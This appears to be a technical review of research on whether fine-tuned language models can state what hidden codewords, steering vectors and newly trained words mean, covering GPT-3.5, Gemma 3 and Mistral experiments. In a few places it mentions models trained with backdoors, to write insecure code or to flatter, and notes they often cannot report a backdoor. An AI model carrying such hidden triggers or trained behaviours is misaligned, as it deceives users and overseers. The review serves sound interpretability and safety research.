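The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a more consistent result. Treutlein and colleagues ran it on every task except Functions, which would have cost too much. GPT-4 had the higher average score on all four, even though they had tuned the settings for GPT-3.5. On Coins, Mixture and Parity, GPT-4 was no better at the training task, so it seems to have been better at using or reporting what it had learned.

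Two models are not enough to establish a trend, however, especially since OpenAI has not published how they differ or exactly how it fine-tunes them. GPT-4 was also no better than GPT-3.5 at stating a coin's exact bias. The one comparison within a family of open models gave mixed results. On Parity, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was better at stating the bits than the 70-billion-parameter version, but the larger model was better at some of the tests that used the bits. All of these models are now old, and the study has no results for any model newer than GPT-4o.

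### Choosing a name is easier than producing one

The Functions task is an apparent exception to the reversal curse. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 only to go from input to output, yet it could often work out the input from the output. Told that qwyxbb(n) = −76, it could answer that n was −75. They suggest that it can do this because the functions are simple and the model already knows how to invert them. If it has learned that qwyxbb subtracts 1, it only needs to add 1. Some inversions are also very easy. One function tests whether a number is at least 3, so if the output is "True", any number from 3 upwards is a correct answer.

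Inverting a function is still a forward question in one important sense, because the question contains the codeword. As for true reverse questions, the main text of *Connecting the Dots* reports that models could "state variable names corresponding to given functions", but its appendix shows that they only had to choose from a list. The question named five functions, asked which of them was n + 5, and required a single letter as the answer. The other tasks with codewords had similar questions:

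| Task | What the model had to find | Names in the prompt | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | the code for a city or country | 5 | 20% |
| Functions | the name of a function | 5 | 20% |
| Coins | the coin most likely to land on a given side | 4 | 25% |
| Parity | any variable with a given value | 4, of which 2 are correct | 50% |

The models did better than their baselines on these questions. In Parity they had to write out the name instead of a letter, but they could copy it from the prompt.

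When a question lists the names, a model may not need any link from meaning to name. It can work out what each name means and pick the one that fits, which amounts to answering several forward questions at once. In their post about *Connecting the Dots*, the researchers count these results as evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model just stores a value with each name. But stored values would be enough to answer such a question. A harder test would ask for the name of the function that adds 5 without listing options, so the model would have to produce six random letters that it had only ever read. None of the five tasks includes this test, and later experiments that ask for a backdoor's trigger this way mostly fail.

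### Naming a chatbot from its behaviour

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) asked models for a chatbot's name without listing any options. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for what one observes, such as rain from a wet lawn. The researchers took two invented chatbots from Berglund and colleagues' 2023 experiment. Pangolin answers in German, and Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers. The researchers added a third, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with a vowel. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, with no examples of the behaviour.

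Imran and colleagues reversed the test by Berglund and colleagues, which had given the model a name and looked for the matching behaviour. They filled the prompt with earlier exchanges in which the model appeared to have shown a behaviour, such as replying in German, and then asked it for its name and how it behaved. They varied the number of exchanges and ran 100 conversations for each number.

After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, and the next most common name came up less than 1% of the time. However, the model already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no examples. GPT-4o failed to identify the other two chatbots, and seeing replies full of vowels even made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini could not reliably infer any of the names. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot,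 which is not surprising, since the examples were in the prompt.

The researchers suggest that Axolotl and Albatross may be harder to produce because each takes three tokens, while Pangolin can take two. They point out that this would not explain why the model also described Pangolin's behaviour more often than the others'.

Two features of the experiment make the Pangolin result less impressive as a reversal. The training data stated the chatbots' behaviour outright, so the model did not have to infer what the name meant. The data was also close to reversal training, because it included questions with Pangolin as the answer, such as which chatbot suits users who want replies in German. The model still had to connect actual German sentences to the description "replies in German".

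Even that step may not involve much reasoning. An earlier write-up, *Cross-context abduction*, raises the possibility that training only ties "Pangolin" to "German", so that any German text prompts the name. Imran and colleagues propose testing this by asking the model which chatbot would not have written these replies. A model relying on association alone would still answer "Pangolin", which would be wrong.

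In a second experiment they moved the examples of behaviour into training as well. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, one that had learned the chatbot descriptions and one that had not. Over seven rounds, the share of words beginning with a vowel in the training replies rose from 30–40% to over 90%. The version that had learned the descriptions reached 50% vowel words after four rounds, while the other needed all seven. Knowing the description seems to have made the behaviour easier to learn. GPT-4o mini showed no such difference.

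The model trained on the descriptions also began calling itself Axolotl more often, with no examples in the prompt. The rate peaked after the second round, stayed above its starting level until the fifth, and then fell below it, even though the replies kept becoming more like Axolotl's. The researchers suggest that the model may have been forgetting the earlier descriptions as it trained on new data. They tried this with only one chatbot, so it is hard to know how widely the result applies.

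## How a codeword's meaning is stored: steering vectors in Gemma 3

Treutlein and colleagues could not examine what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-3.5, because OpenAI keeps the model's weights private. In July 2025, Wang and colleagues repeated the Locations and Functions tasks on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, whose weights Google publishes, and examined the adapters that training produced. They found that an adapter often does little more than add one fixed direction to the model's activations, and that this can be enough for the model to say what a codeword means.

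### One layer or all of them

Each layer of Gemma has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each token separately. Wang and colleagues put LoRA adapters of rank 64 only on the MLP blocks. One version had adapters on all three MLP weight matrices in every layer. The other had one adapter in a single layer, on the matrix that produces the MLP block's output. They trained the single-layer version at many layers to see where it worked.

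As they describe the tasks, each model had to learn one hidden city or function, and the test questions were much like those for GPT-3.5.

Gemma often passed these tests with an adapter on one well-chosen layer, but almost never with adapters on every layer, which have far more trainable weights. For the function 3x + 2, layer 2 was best, and accuracy stayed high through the early and middle layers. For Tokyo, which was harder, layer 15 was best, and the published results show some success only around layers 14 to 16.

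Wang and colleagues suggest that the single-layer adapter probably avoids overfitting, which means fitting the training examples in a way that doesn't carry over to other questions. This is plausible because the single-layer adapter adds about 1.2 million weights, while the all-layer version adds well over a hundred times as many. That may be enough for the all-layer version to learn the distances without connecting them to Tokyo.

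But the paper makes this suggestion only in a footnote, and it doesn't report how well the all-layer version predicted distances or function outputs. If that version predicted them well for new inputs, it had learned the task in a way that didn't help it state the meaning. If it did well only on its training examples, it had overfitted in the usual sense. It could instead have trained badly because the settings were wrong for so many adapters. It's also unclear why GPT-3.5 avoided the same problem.

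### From an adapter to a single vector

An adapter adds BAx to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input at a given token, so the addition can change from token to token. If the adapter had rank 1, every addition would lie along the same line, because B would have only one column. A rank-64 adapter can combine 64 independent directions, so the direction it adds can also vary between tokens.

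To see what the adapter added, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a training example and on an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleets in 1805. At each of the last 20 tokens of each text, they subtracted the MLP's output without the adapter from its output with the adapter. They skipped the earliest tokens, where the differences sometimes spike.

They then compared the 40 resulting vectors by cosine similarity:

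cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Gemma's activations have 3,840 numbers per token, and two random directions in a space that large nearly always have a similarity within 0.05 of zero. The 40 vectors form 780 pairs, and almost all had a similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter was using essentially one direction although it had 64 available.

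Cosine similarity ignores length, and an absolute value ignores sign, so the adapter could still add more of this direction at some tokens than at others. To test whether that variation mattered, the researchers extracted one direction from a text's 20 differences, either by scaling them to the same length and averaging them or by taking their first principal component, the direction that accounts for the most variation among them. They set the vector's length to the average amount the adapter had added along that direction. Then they removed the adapter and added only this vector at every token.

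Gemma could still describe the function. In the early layers, the extracted vectors could match the adapter, but their results varied more between training runs and were worse overall. So the single direction accounts for much, but not all, of what the adapter did.

An adapter trained on a function or a city adds its direction even when Gemma is reading about Nelson, probably because the codeword appeared throughout the training data, so the adapter never had to learn when to stay off. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes the same kind of constant shift in 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects such as false facts about baking. The average difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning revealed the subject, even on the first few tokens of random web text. The researchers suspect a form of overfitting, and mixing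 ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the shift.

The constant vector may therefore result largely from narrow training data. With the Tokyo vector always added, Gemma might well call any unfamiliar code Tokyo. A constant vector also wouldn't work in the original experiments, where one GPT-3.5 model had to learn five cities or 19 functions, each under a different name. An adapter could handle several names by adding a different direction at each codeword, but training a model on only one codeword can't test whether it would.

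### Training only the vector

Wang and colleagues next replaced the adapter with a single vector, which they added to the output of one layer's MLP. For cities and functions, they added it only at the codeword's tokens. They started the vector at random values and trained it with all of Gemma's weights frozen. Gemma predicted a distance from the hidden city, and the algorithm, as in ordinary training, adjusted the vector's 3,840 numbers slightly to make the correct distance more probable.

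On the city and function tests, these vectors did as well as the adapters or better, although they were optimised only to make Gemma predict distances and directions, not to make it say "Tokyo". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar match between vectors and adapters for trained behaviours such as writing insecure code.

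The researchers chose where to add the vector, so they supplied the link between codeword and meaning. An ordinary fine-tuned model has to learn that link as well as the meaning. The experiment therefore shows that one direction can be enough to encode a meaning, but it doesn't show how a model learns which codeword has that meaning.

Because the vector is added only at the codeword, this version of Gemma also can only guess when asked which code stands for Tokyo without a list of codes. The codeword isn't in the prompt, so the model that answers is exactly the original Gemma, which was never trained on the code. If the question lists five codes, the vector is added at the right one and gives the model information it can use to choose. GPT-3.5 could choose a code from a list, and perhaps its fine-tuning also changed mainly how it read the code. A constant vector added at every token would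 not help the model produce an unlisted code either, since it contains the meaning but not the code's spelling.

### Why the model could then state the meaning

Wang and colleagues propose a "fuzzy hypothesis" that Gemma already represents the concept and has circuits that use it for many purposes. On this hypothesis, training finds a vector that moves the activations towards that existing representation.

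When Gemma reads "Tokyo", the activations at that word contain information that later layers can use to estimate a distance, name the country or repeat the city's name. When it reads an unfamiliar code, the activations contain nothing of the kind. Call the activations h and the trained vector v. Training looks for a v such that

distance(h_code + v) ≈ distance(h_Tokyo)

for every distance question in the data. The later layers are frozen, so v can succeed only by giving them something they already know how to use. Making the code look like Tokyo would improve all the distance predictions at once. If the layers that produce names and countries use the same information as those that estimate distances, then it also follows that

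name(h_code + v) ≈ name(h_Tokyo)

and Gemma can say "Tokyo" as easily as it can estimate a distance. It does not have to work out the city from remembered distances when someone asks the question. That search took place during training, as Evans suggested it might. For functions, the account also supports Steven Byrnes's view that fine-tuning only ties a new name to a familiar rule.

The second equation doesn't automatically follow from the first. Distances depend only on location, and Yokohama is about 30 km from Tokyo. A vector that gave later layers only the right coordinates would produce correct distances without determining the city's name. Training might still produce a vector that means Tokyo, because a famous city is represented strongly and in many ways. That would fit GPT-3.5's tendency to answer Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara. Wang and colleagues don't test this.

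The hypothesis offers a more specific explanation of the all-layer failure than overfitting alone. A single vector has to work through Gemma's existing circuits, while adapters on every layer can alter those circuits and could build a separate path from codeword to distance that never involves the concept of Tokyo. A model with such a path would be able to use the codeword but not say what it means.

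GPT-3.5 behaved somewhat like this on the Functions task, where skill at applying a function was only weakly correlated with skill at defining it. If both skills relied on one shared representation, the correlation should have been stronger. Random variation between runs may explain some of the mismatch, but probably not the model that calculated 1.75x well and kept getting its definition wrong.

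### The trained vector does not resemble the obvious one

If training moves the code towards Tokyo, there is a simple way to guess the vector in advance. Take the average activations when Gemma reads the real name in many contexts, and subtract the activations for the codeword:

v_naive = mean h_Tokyo − h_code

Wang and colleagues built such vectors and found that, in early layers, they also worked well on the test questions. But the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with these naive vectors. A function's trained vector was no closer to its own naive vector than to those of other functions. Five vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds also had low similarity to one another.

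Vectors can differ a great deal and still do the same thing if the model ignores most of what is in them. Suppose two vectors share a useful part s, and each also has an irrelevant part n of its own, at right angles to s and to the other vector's irrelevant part. If the irrelevant parts have equal length, then

cos(v₁, v₂) = |s|² / (|s|² + |n|²)

The similarity is 0.5 if the irrelevant part is as long as the useful part, and only 0.1 if it is three times as long. Wang and colleagues started every vector in a random direction and didn't use weight decay, which would have gradually shrunk the parts of a vector that didn't help with the training task. The irrelevant part of each starting vector may therefore have remained after training.

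Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the general case for this. For small changes, a model's output shifts by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix describing how sensitive the output is to each direction in the activations. If n is a direction that the output does not respond to, then Jn = 0 and

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

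No test of the model's answers could distinguish v from v + n. In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, researchers steered traits such as formality and politeness, then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector. This made a negligible difference on average. Because the original vector was still present, the result shows only that steering still works when some noise is added.

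Their comparison of two methods for finding a vector is more relevant to the Gemma puzzle. The two methods gave vectors with similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the models' outputs scored about the same with either vector. The matching scores would be impressive only if both vectors had a strong effect, since two vectors that did little would also give similar results.

There is also evidence that directions are not freely interchangeable. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied vectors trained to improve a model's reasoning, and trained two replacements at right angles to the original vector. Neither performed as well, as one would expect if the original had a useful part that the replacements were not allowed to contain.

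Irrelevant parts could easily explain why different seeds give different vectors. They less easily explain why a function's trained vector was no closer to its own naive vector than to the others, since even a small useful part should have made it slightly closer. Either the useful part is tiny compared with everything else in the two vectors, or the trained vector gets the same answers without imitating the real name. Comparing activations a few layers later would help decide between these, because if the trained vector does imitate the real name, the code and the name should look more alike once Gemma has begun to process them.

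### Reading a vector as words

Researchers can also try to read a vector directly with a method called the logit lens. A model's final step compares its activations with a stored direction for every token in its vocabulary and makes the closest tokens the most probable. The logit lens applies that step to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

This worked best on a task without a codeword, where Gemma learned to always choose the safer of two options. The table combines the published list for Tokyo with two lists for safe choices from *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, an early write-up of the same project.

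| Vector | Some of the closest tokens | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Safe choices, extracted from an adapter | "reduce" (in Chinese), "cautious", "limiting", "cautions" | 0.10 |
| Safe choices, trained from scratch | "titleImageUrl", "revolve" and "reduce" (both in Chinese), "JDBC" | 0.06 |
| Tokyo, extracted from an adapter | "teger", "URI", "engender", "arrer" | 0.07 |

The tokens furthest from the extracted safety vector included "thrilling" and "exhilarating", so its opposite direction was readable too. The trained safety vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the extracted one and was much harder to read, even though it worked slightly better on the trained task. Nothing in the Tokyo list suggests Japan or a city, and Wang and colleagues say the extracted vectors for their other tasks were not readable either. The abstract of their workshop version has the vector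 "often" promoting interpretable tokens, but the full paper has "sometimes", which fits these lists better.

The similarities are small. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, and if their directions were random, the best match for a meaningless vector would have a similarity of about 0.07, which is also the similarity of the top token for Tokyo. Only the first row stands out, mainly because so many of its words mean the same thing. The published top ten tokens for one safety vector include "lowering" and "cautious", but also "clarinet".

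A vector can contain a meaning that the logit lens doesn't reveal. The lens skips all the layers between the vector and the output, and the best layer was 2 for the function and 15 for Tokyo, out of nearly 50. At those layers, the vector may be in a form that later layers can use but that doesn't yet resemble any output word. The best layer for safe choices was 22, where Gemma may be closer to choosing its answer.

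In a method called Patchscope, researchers insert the vector into the model's activations while it processes a short prompt, let the later layers run, and see which token the model predicts next. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used Patchscope and the logit lens on its fine-tuned models. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Using Patchscope on the Tokyo vector would be an obvious next experiment, though Wang and colleagues had already done something somewhat similar by adding the vector and asking Gemma which city the code stood for.

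### Meanings the model has no concept for

All of this depends on Gemma having a suitable concept before fine-tuning. It certainly has one for Tokyo. It may not have one for 3x + 2, but its pretraining data included plenty of multiplication by 3 and addition of 2, and a vector could perhaps combine the two. GPT-3.5's success with x + 883 also suggests that a model doesn't need an existing concept for each rule if it has concepts for the parts.

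It is unsettled whether a steering vector can add something new to a model. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) starts from the working assumption that a vector can only amplify features the model already has. In its experiments on mathematics problems, vectors usually performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning, and LoRA adapters closed most of the remaining gap. The paper treats this as direct evidence for the assumption, but its argument already relies on it. The results show that vectors can substantially improve a frozen model's performance, but not whether they fell short of full fine-tuning because the model lacked some concepts or because a vector is a cruder tool.

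The invented Atlantic cities in Park's experiment come closer to testing the hypothesis, because no existing city could serve as their meaning. The hypothesis would predict the failure to generalise after training on distances, but not the success after training on angles, so a missing concept can't fully explain the results. The models had already learned the map on which the invented cities were placed, so training may only have had to find each city's position on it, which some tasks make easier than others.

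None of the tasks that Wang and colleagues chose involved a meaning that can't be put together from anything the model already represents, which would be a harder case. They also didn't repeat Coins or Parity, where the meaning was a probability or a single bit. Their account doesn't explain why Gemma learned the backdoor behaviour they trained into it but couldn't report having a backdoor. They see the larger open problem as finding out when training leads to a simple, general solution, such as a single direction.

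## A new word trained into a frozen model

Wang and colleagues added their vectors at a codeword's tokens partway through Gemma's layers. A related method, neologism learning, places a trained vector for a new word where ordinary words enter the model, so a user can type the new word in a sentence. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed it in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* as a way to name concepts that existing words describe badly. In a larger follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a model what its new words meant.

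### Training a single embedding

A language model starts by replacing each token with a list of numbers, the token's *embedding*. In Gemma 3 4B, which Hewitt and colleagues used, an embedding has 2,560 numbers. Neologism learning adds one token to the vocabulary and trains only its embedding, leaving every other weight frozen. The new embedding starts as a copy of an existing word's embedding. The researchers used "accurate" or "single" because neither word has much to do with the behaviour they wanted to teach. They write the new word as "~short" or "~flattery" for their own convenience, but Gemma receives only the embedding, not the spelling.

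For ~short, the researchers took 700 questions from LIMA, a public collection of varied instructions, and added "Give me a ~short answer" to each. They gave the same questions to a stronger model with the instruction "Be as concise as possible" and used its replies, three per question, as the *chosen* responses. Each chosen response is paired with a *rejected* one, which represents the model's default behaviour. The data contains no statement that the word means "short".

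Training looks for the embedding e that gives the lowest average loss over prompts x, chosen responses y_c and rejected responses y_r:

min over e of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

L = −log σ(β(r_c − r_r)) − log σ(βr_c)

Here r_c is the logarithm of how many times more probable the chosen response has become since training began, and r_r is the same for the rejected response. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. (The published formula has a plus sign where the first term needs a minus, apparently a misprint. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, who repeated the method on another model, use the minus.)

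At the start of training, r_c and r_r are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. Suppose β is 0.2, and training makes the chosen response about 22,000 times more probable and the rejected one about 22,000 times less probable. Then r_c is 10, r_r is −10 and the loss falls to 0.145. Changes of this size are not extreme for texts of this length. The first term of the loss falls as the gap between the two responses widens, and the second falls as the chosen response becomes more probable. Without the second term, training could lower the loss by making both responses less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability fell faster.

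The new word therefore comes to mean whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, including differences the researchers didn't intend, such as a change of tone.

### From 787 words to 54

Gemma's answers average 787.1 words by default, and the chosen responses for ~short average 90.1. When the researchers added "Give me a ~short answer" to 100 new questions, the average was 54.0 words. They express this as the share of the gap that the word closes:

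(787.1 − 54.0) / (787.1 − 90.1) = 733.1 / 697.0 = 105%

A score above 100% means that the word overshot and Gemma's answers were shorter than the ones it was trained on. Across seven behaviours, the average score was 92%. The exception was a word for long answers, which raised the average answer length from 778 words to 1,046, compared with 1,512 in its training data.

The rejected responses mattered more for some words than for others. When the researchers trained on the chosen responses alone, ~short still closed 103% of the gap, but a word for overusing "like" fell from 103% to 30%, and one for flattery from 103% to 65%. Most of the text in a reply full of "like" is ordinary, so the contrast with a rejected response probably helps training isolate the overuse.

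Park and colleagues got a similar result for brevity on Mistral 7B, another open model. Their new word cut answers from 303 words to 53, against a target of 41. Giving Mistral the English instruction used to write the training data cut them to 55, so the new word had no real advantage over English for a concept this simple.

How much these vectors behave like words, rather than just switches, depends on how they were trained. Five of Hewitt and colleagues' words closed 101% of the gap on average in the exact sentence used in training, but only 75% in test phrasings. Training on several phrasings, including negated ones such as "not ~short", raised the average on the test phrasings to 96%. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) found that new words trained separately for individual skills can also work together in one prompt without retraining.

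### Asking Gemma what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of each word and gave it a 12-item questionnaire. In the questionnaire, Gemma had to give synonyms, describe "~short responses", name the sentiment it would answer with, and write an instruction that would cause the behaviour. Each item ended with the sentence from training, "Give me a ~short answer". The researchers wrote the opening of Gemma's reply, such as "Okay, ~short responses are characterized by", so that it would not skip the question.

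They kept the training sentence so that the new word would work as it had in training. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) took the same precaution with new tokens trained to help a vision model detect objects. The researchers asked the model, in the format used for training, to describe the objects. They then condensed its replies into an ordinary prompt, which did as well as the best automatic prompt search they tested.

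Some of Gemma's descriptions were good, even though the training data contained no descriptions. It described the responses for the single-sentence word as "complete, self-contained sentences expressed in exactly one sentence". For a word trained on incorrect answers, it mentioned "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt" and compared the answers to "a digital shrug".

Gemma's synonyms for the new words were stranger. For ~short, it gave "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding", where a person would say "brief". For the word for incorrect answers, it gave "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro", and for the word for overusing "like", it gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

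The starting embeddings explain much of this. The word ~short began as a copy of "accurate", and the words for incorrect answers and for "like" began as copies of "single". The word for single-sentence answers also began as "accurate", and in one reply about it Gemma gave an example of an "accurate" answer, although the prompt didn't contain that word. Training changed the vector's effect on Gemma's answers but left enough of the old meaning for Gemma to report it.

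A new word's synonyms don't always resemble the word it was started from. Park and colleagues started their words from "general", but Mistral's synonyms for the short-answer word were "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct". "Momentary" and "fleeting" have the wrong sense, though, because they describe something short in time.

### Putting the synonym in place of the word

Gemma might have made up any of these answers, so Hewitt and colleagues tested them with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the request with Gemma's description of it, asking for "a precise answer", for example. If "precise" means the same to Gemma as ~short, the responses should be about as short. They averaged 451 words, which closes 48% of the gap.

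The idea came from an early experiment with a word trained on single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for ten synonyms, Gemma wrote that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "absence", "void" and "lack". They first took this for a negative result, according to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the project. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and its tiramisu recipe was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

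The effect also appeared in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never received the trained vector. Its median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call a word like "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because people see no connection between it and the new word, but it changes a model's behaviour in much the same way.

To test the longer descriptions, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense all 12 questionnaire answers into one instruction. The table gives the share of the gap closed by each new word, by that instruction and by the most effective synonym.

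| Trained behaviour | Starting word | New word | Instruction from description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | 24% (voluminous) |
| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | 58% (identical) |
| Single sentence | accurate | 98% | 98% | 86% (statement) |
| Overusing "like" | single | 103% | 32% | 5% (single) |
| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | 33% (unparalleled) |
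| Refusing to answer | single | 95% | 76% | 44% (nonfunctional) |
| Incorrect answers | single | 103% | 127% | 24% (tiny) |

The instructions closed 83% of the gap on average and the best synonyms 39%. The synonym that Gemma offered most often closed only 25%.

A high score doesn't always mean the description was right. The instruction for incorrect answers, which scored 127%, was to reply with a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters. An LLM judge marks such a reply as wrong. But the stronger model that wrote the training responses was told to give a factually wrong or fatally flawed answer, and it presumably did so in normal sentences. Someone who read Gemma's description would expect gibberish and might not recognise a confident factual error as the trained behaviour.

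The opposite happened with long answers. Gemma's synonyms included "extensive" and "lengthy", the words a person would choose. Yet asking for a lengthy answer added only about 100 words, evidently because Gemma doesn't write much more when asked to. Substitution therefore measures both whether a word is correct and how strongly the model responds to it.

The instructions may also contain things that Gemma never stated. In its 12 replies about the "like" word, Gemma described short, isolated thoughts and an enthusiastic tone. It constantly overused "like" in those replies but didn't report doing so. Gemini's summary still included an instruction to use fillers such as "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini inferred this from how the replies were written.

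The same problem probably affects the 100% for flattery. Gemma described ~flattery responses once as robotic and overly formal, and twice as a playful way of avoiding a direct answer, even as it told the user how brilliant they were. Gemini's instruction began with a warm compliment to the user. The 83% average therefore measures what a capable reader can work out from Gemma's statements and behaviour combined.

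The synonym scores have no baseline like the shuffled one for codewords. Hewitt and colleagues don't report results for unrelated words, such as asking for "a table answer". The closest test is "accurate", the supposedly neutral starting word for ~short, which closed 27% of the gap by itself. That makes the 36% for "exact" much less impressive. The phrase "Give me a ... answer" can't explain the whole effect, though, because asking for "a record answer" didn't change the number of sentences. "Lack" closed 65% of the gap by the same measure, and it would be useful to know how many random nouns close as much of it.

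### What the frozen weights rule out

Fine-tuning a whole model may change how it answers questions about itself along with its behaviour, but that cannot happen when the model is frozen. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point out that the model's output is identical to the original's whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word. Everything Gemma has retained from the training examples is in one vector, so any correct description must come from how the unchanged model processes that vector.

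So Gemma is doing something more like interpreting an unfamiliar word than remembering its training in any ordinary sense. It helps that the word's embedding was fitted to Gemma's later layers. Like the vector for Tokyo, the embedding carries information that the model can put into words without being trained to report it.

Training on descriptions can also change a model's behaviour. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a single new embedding in a frozen Llama 3.1 8B on 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, with the new token replacing that word. Telling the model to generate the token raised its rate of made-up answers from 28.7% to 31.2%, and telling it not to lowered the rate to 21.9%, mostly because the model declined more questions. Using the ordinary word "hallucinations" in the negative instruction lowered the rate slightly further, to 19.1%.

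A model may be unable to describe a vector that reliably produces a behaviour. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) showed that a vector trained as a prompt can come within 2% of the best performance on a task while the words nearest to it describe a different or even contradictory task. Asking the model works better than looking up the nearest words. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) had models describe trained prompt vectors and found that the descriptions became more faithful as the vectors got better at their tasks.

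However, performance doesn't explain the pattern in Gemma. The "like" word worked almost perfectly, but Gemma could not describe it, while the word for long answers worked poorly and got the most sensible synonyms. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate model to translate the vectors into text, rather than asking the original model. When used as prompts, the translations kept an average of 32% of the original vectors' performance.

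Gemma's questionnaire results are also hard to interpret because the new word affects the reply that is supposed to describe it. "Give me a ~wrong answer" at the end of a question is a request for an incorrect answer. When Gemma replied that its tone would be "friendly and helpful", it may have misread the vector, or it may have given a wrong answer because the vector was trained to make it do so.

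Gemma also could not have answered a reverse question, such as which word makes its answers short, because the researchers prevented it from writing the new words. Park and colleagues did not block Mistral from writing theirs. When they asked it about ~kidmode, a word trained on answers suitable for children, it sometimes produced made-up words, such as "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. They suspect these were failed attempts to write ~kidmode, since the word had appeared in Mistral's training prompts but never in the responses.

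### Whether a machine-only synonym states the meaning

"Lack" is arguably a correct answer. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that "lack" and the new word both make Gemma respond in a clipped tone, while explicitly asking for a single sentence does not. If the training responses had that tone, it was part of what the word meant, and "lack" captures a part of the meaning that the researchers' own label omits.

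Other work has found text that models can interpret but people mostly can't. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and McCabe (2023) replaced ordinary prompts with unintelligible ones that had similar effects, and these also worked on other models. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) suggests that models process such text by filtering out the noise and inferring the meaning from the remaining words.

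"Lack" may be less alien than it looks, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing from it. Papernotes, a website that summarises conference papers, reports in its entry on *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* that GPT-5 also gave shorter replies to "lack" and sometimes mentioned "laconic", so it may have read the word as a misspelling.

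Still, people ask for a self-report because they want to know what the model will do. Someone who didn't know how the word for incorrect answers was trained would learn nothing from "small" or "tiny". Substituting those words for the new one would not help them much, since scoring the result requires a measure of the trained behaviour, which they couldn't choose without knowing the behaviour. They could ask for "a tiny answer" and study the replies, but they could just as easily study the replies to the new word.

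A machine-only synonym is therefore evidence that the model treats two words alike, but it doesn't state a meaning in plain language. A satisfactory answer should work in the model and let a reader predict the behaviour. Gemma's description of the single-sentence word meets both conditions. "Lengthy" meets only the second. "Identical", as a synonym for "short", meets only the first, and only partially.

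The most interesting test would use a concept that has no English name. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for one such concept, responses that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in its prompt. The researchers don't report asking Gemma what the word means.

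## Risky choices, insecure code and a secret word: models asked to describe their trained behaviour

Researchers have asked models to explain codewords and new words. They have also trained habits into models, such as taking gambles, and then asked the models to describe themselves. In the best-known result, from January 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to be risk-seeking or risk-averse and found that the models could report which they were, even though the training data contained only examples of choices and never described the model. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues suggest two possible explanations in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). The model may have some access to its own tendencies, or the training that made it choose risky options may also have made it call itself risky.

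*Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 12B. In one training question, for example, Gemma had to choose between two memes to post, one of which could get either 1,000 likes or none, and reply with a single letter. No question labelled an option as risky or safe. Gemma made the trained choice on about 97% of new questions.

### Three behaviours and the questions about them

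Bozoukov and colleagues re-ran three of the January tasks on open models in November 2025, using a different model for each:

- Gemma 2 9B learned to take risks, for example by preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one.
- Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, learned to write code with security flaws.
- Gemma 2 27B learned to play Make Me Say.

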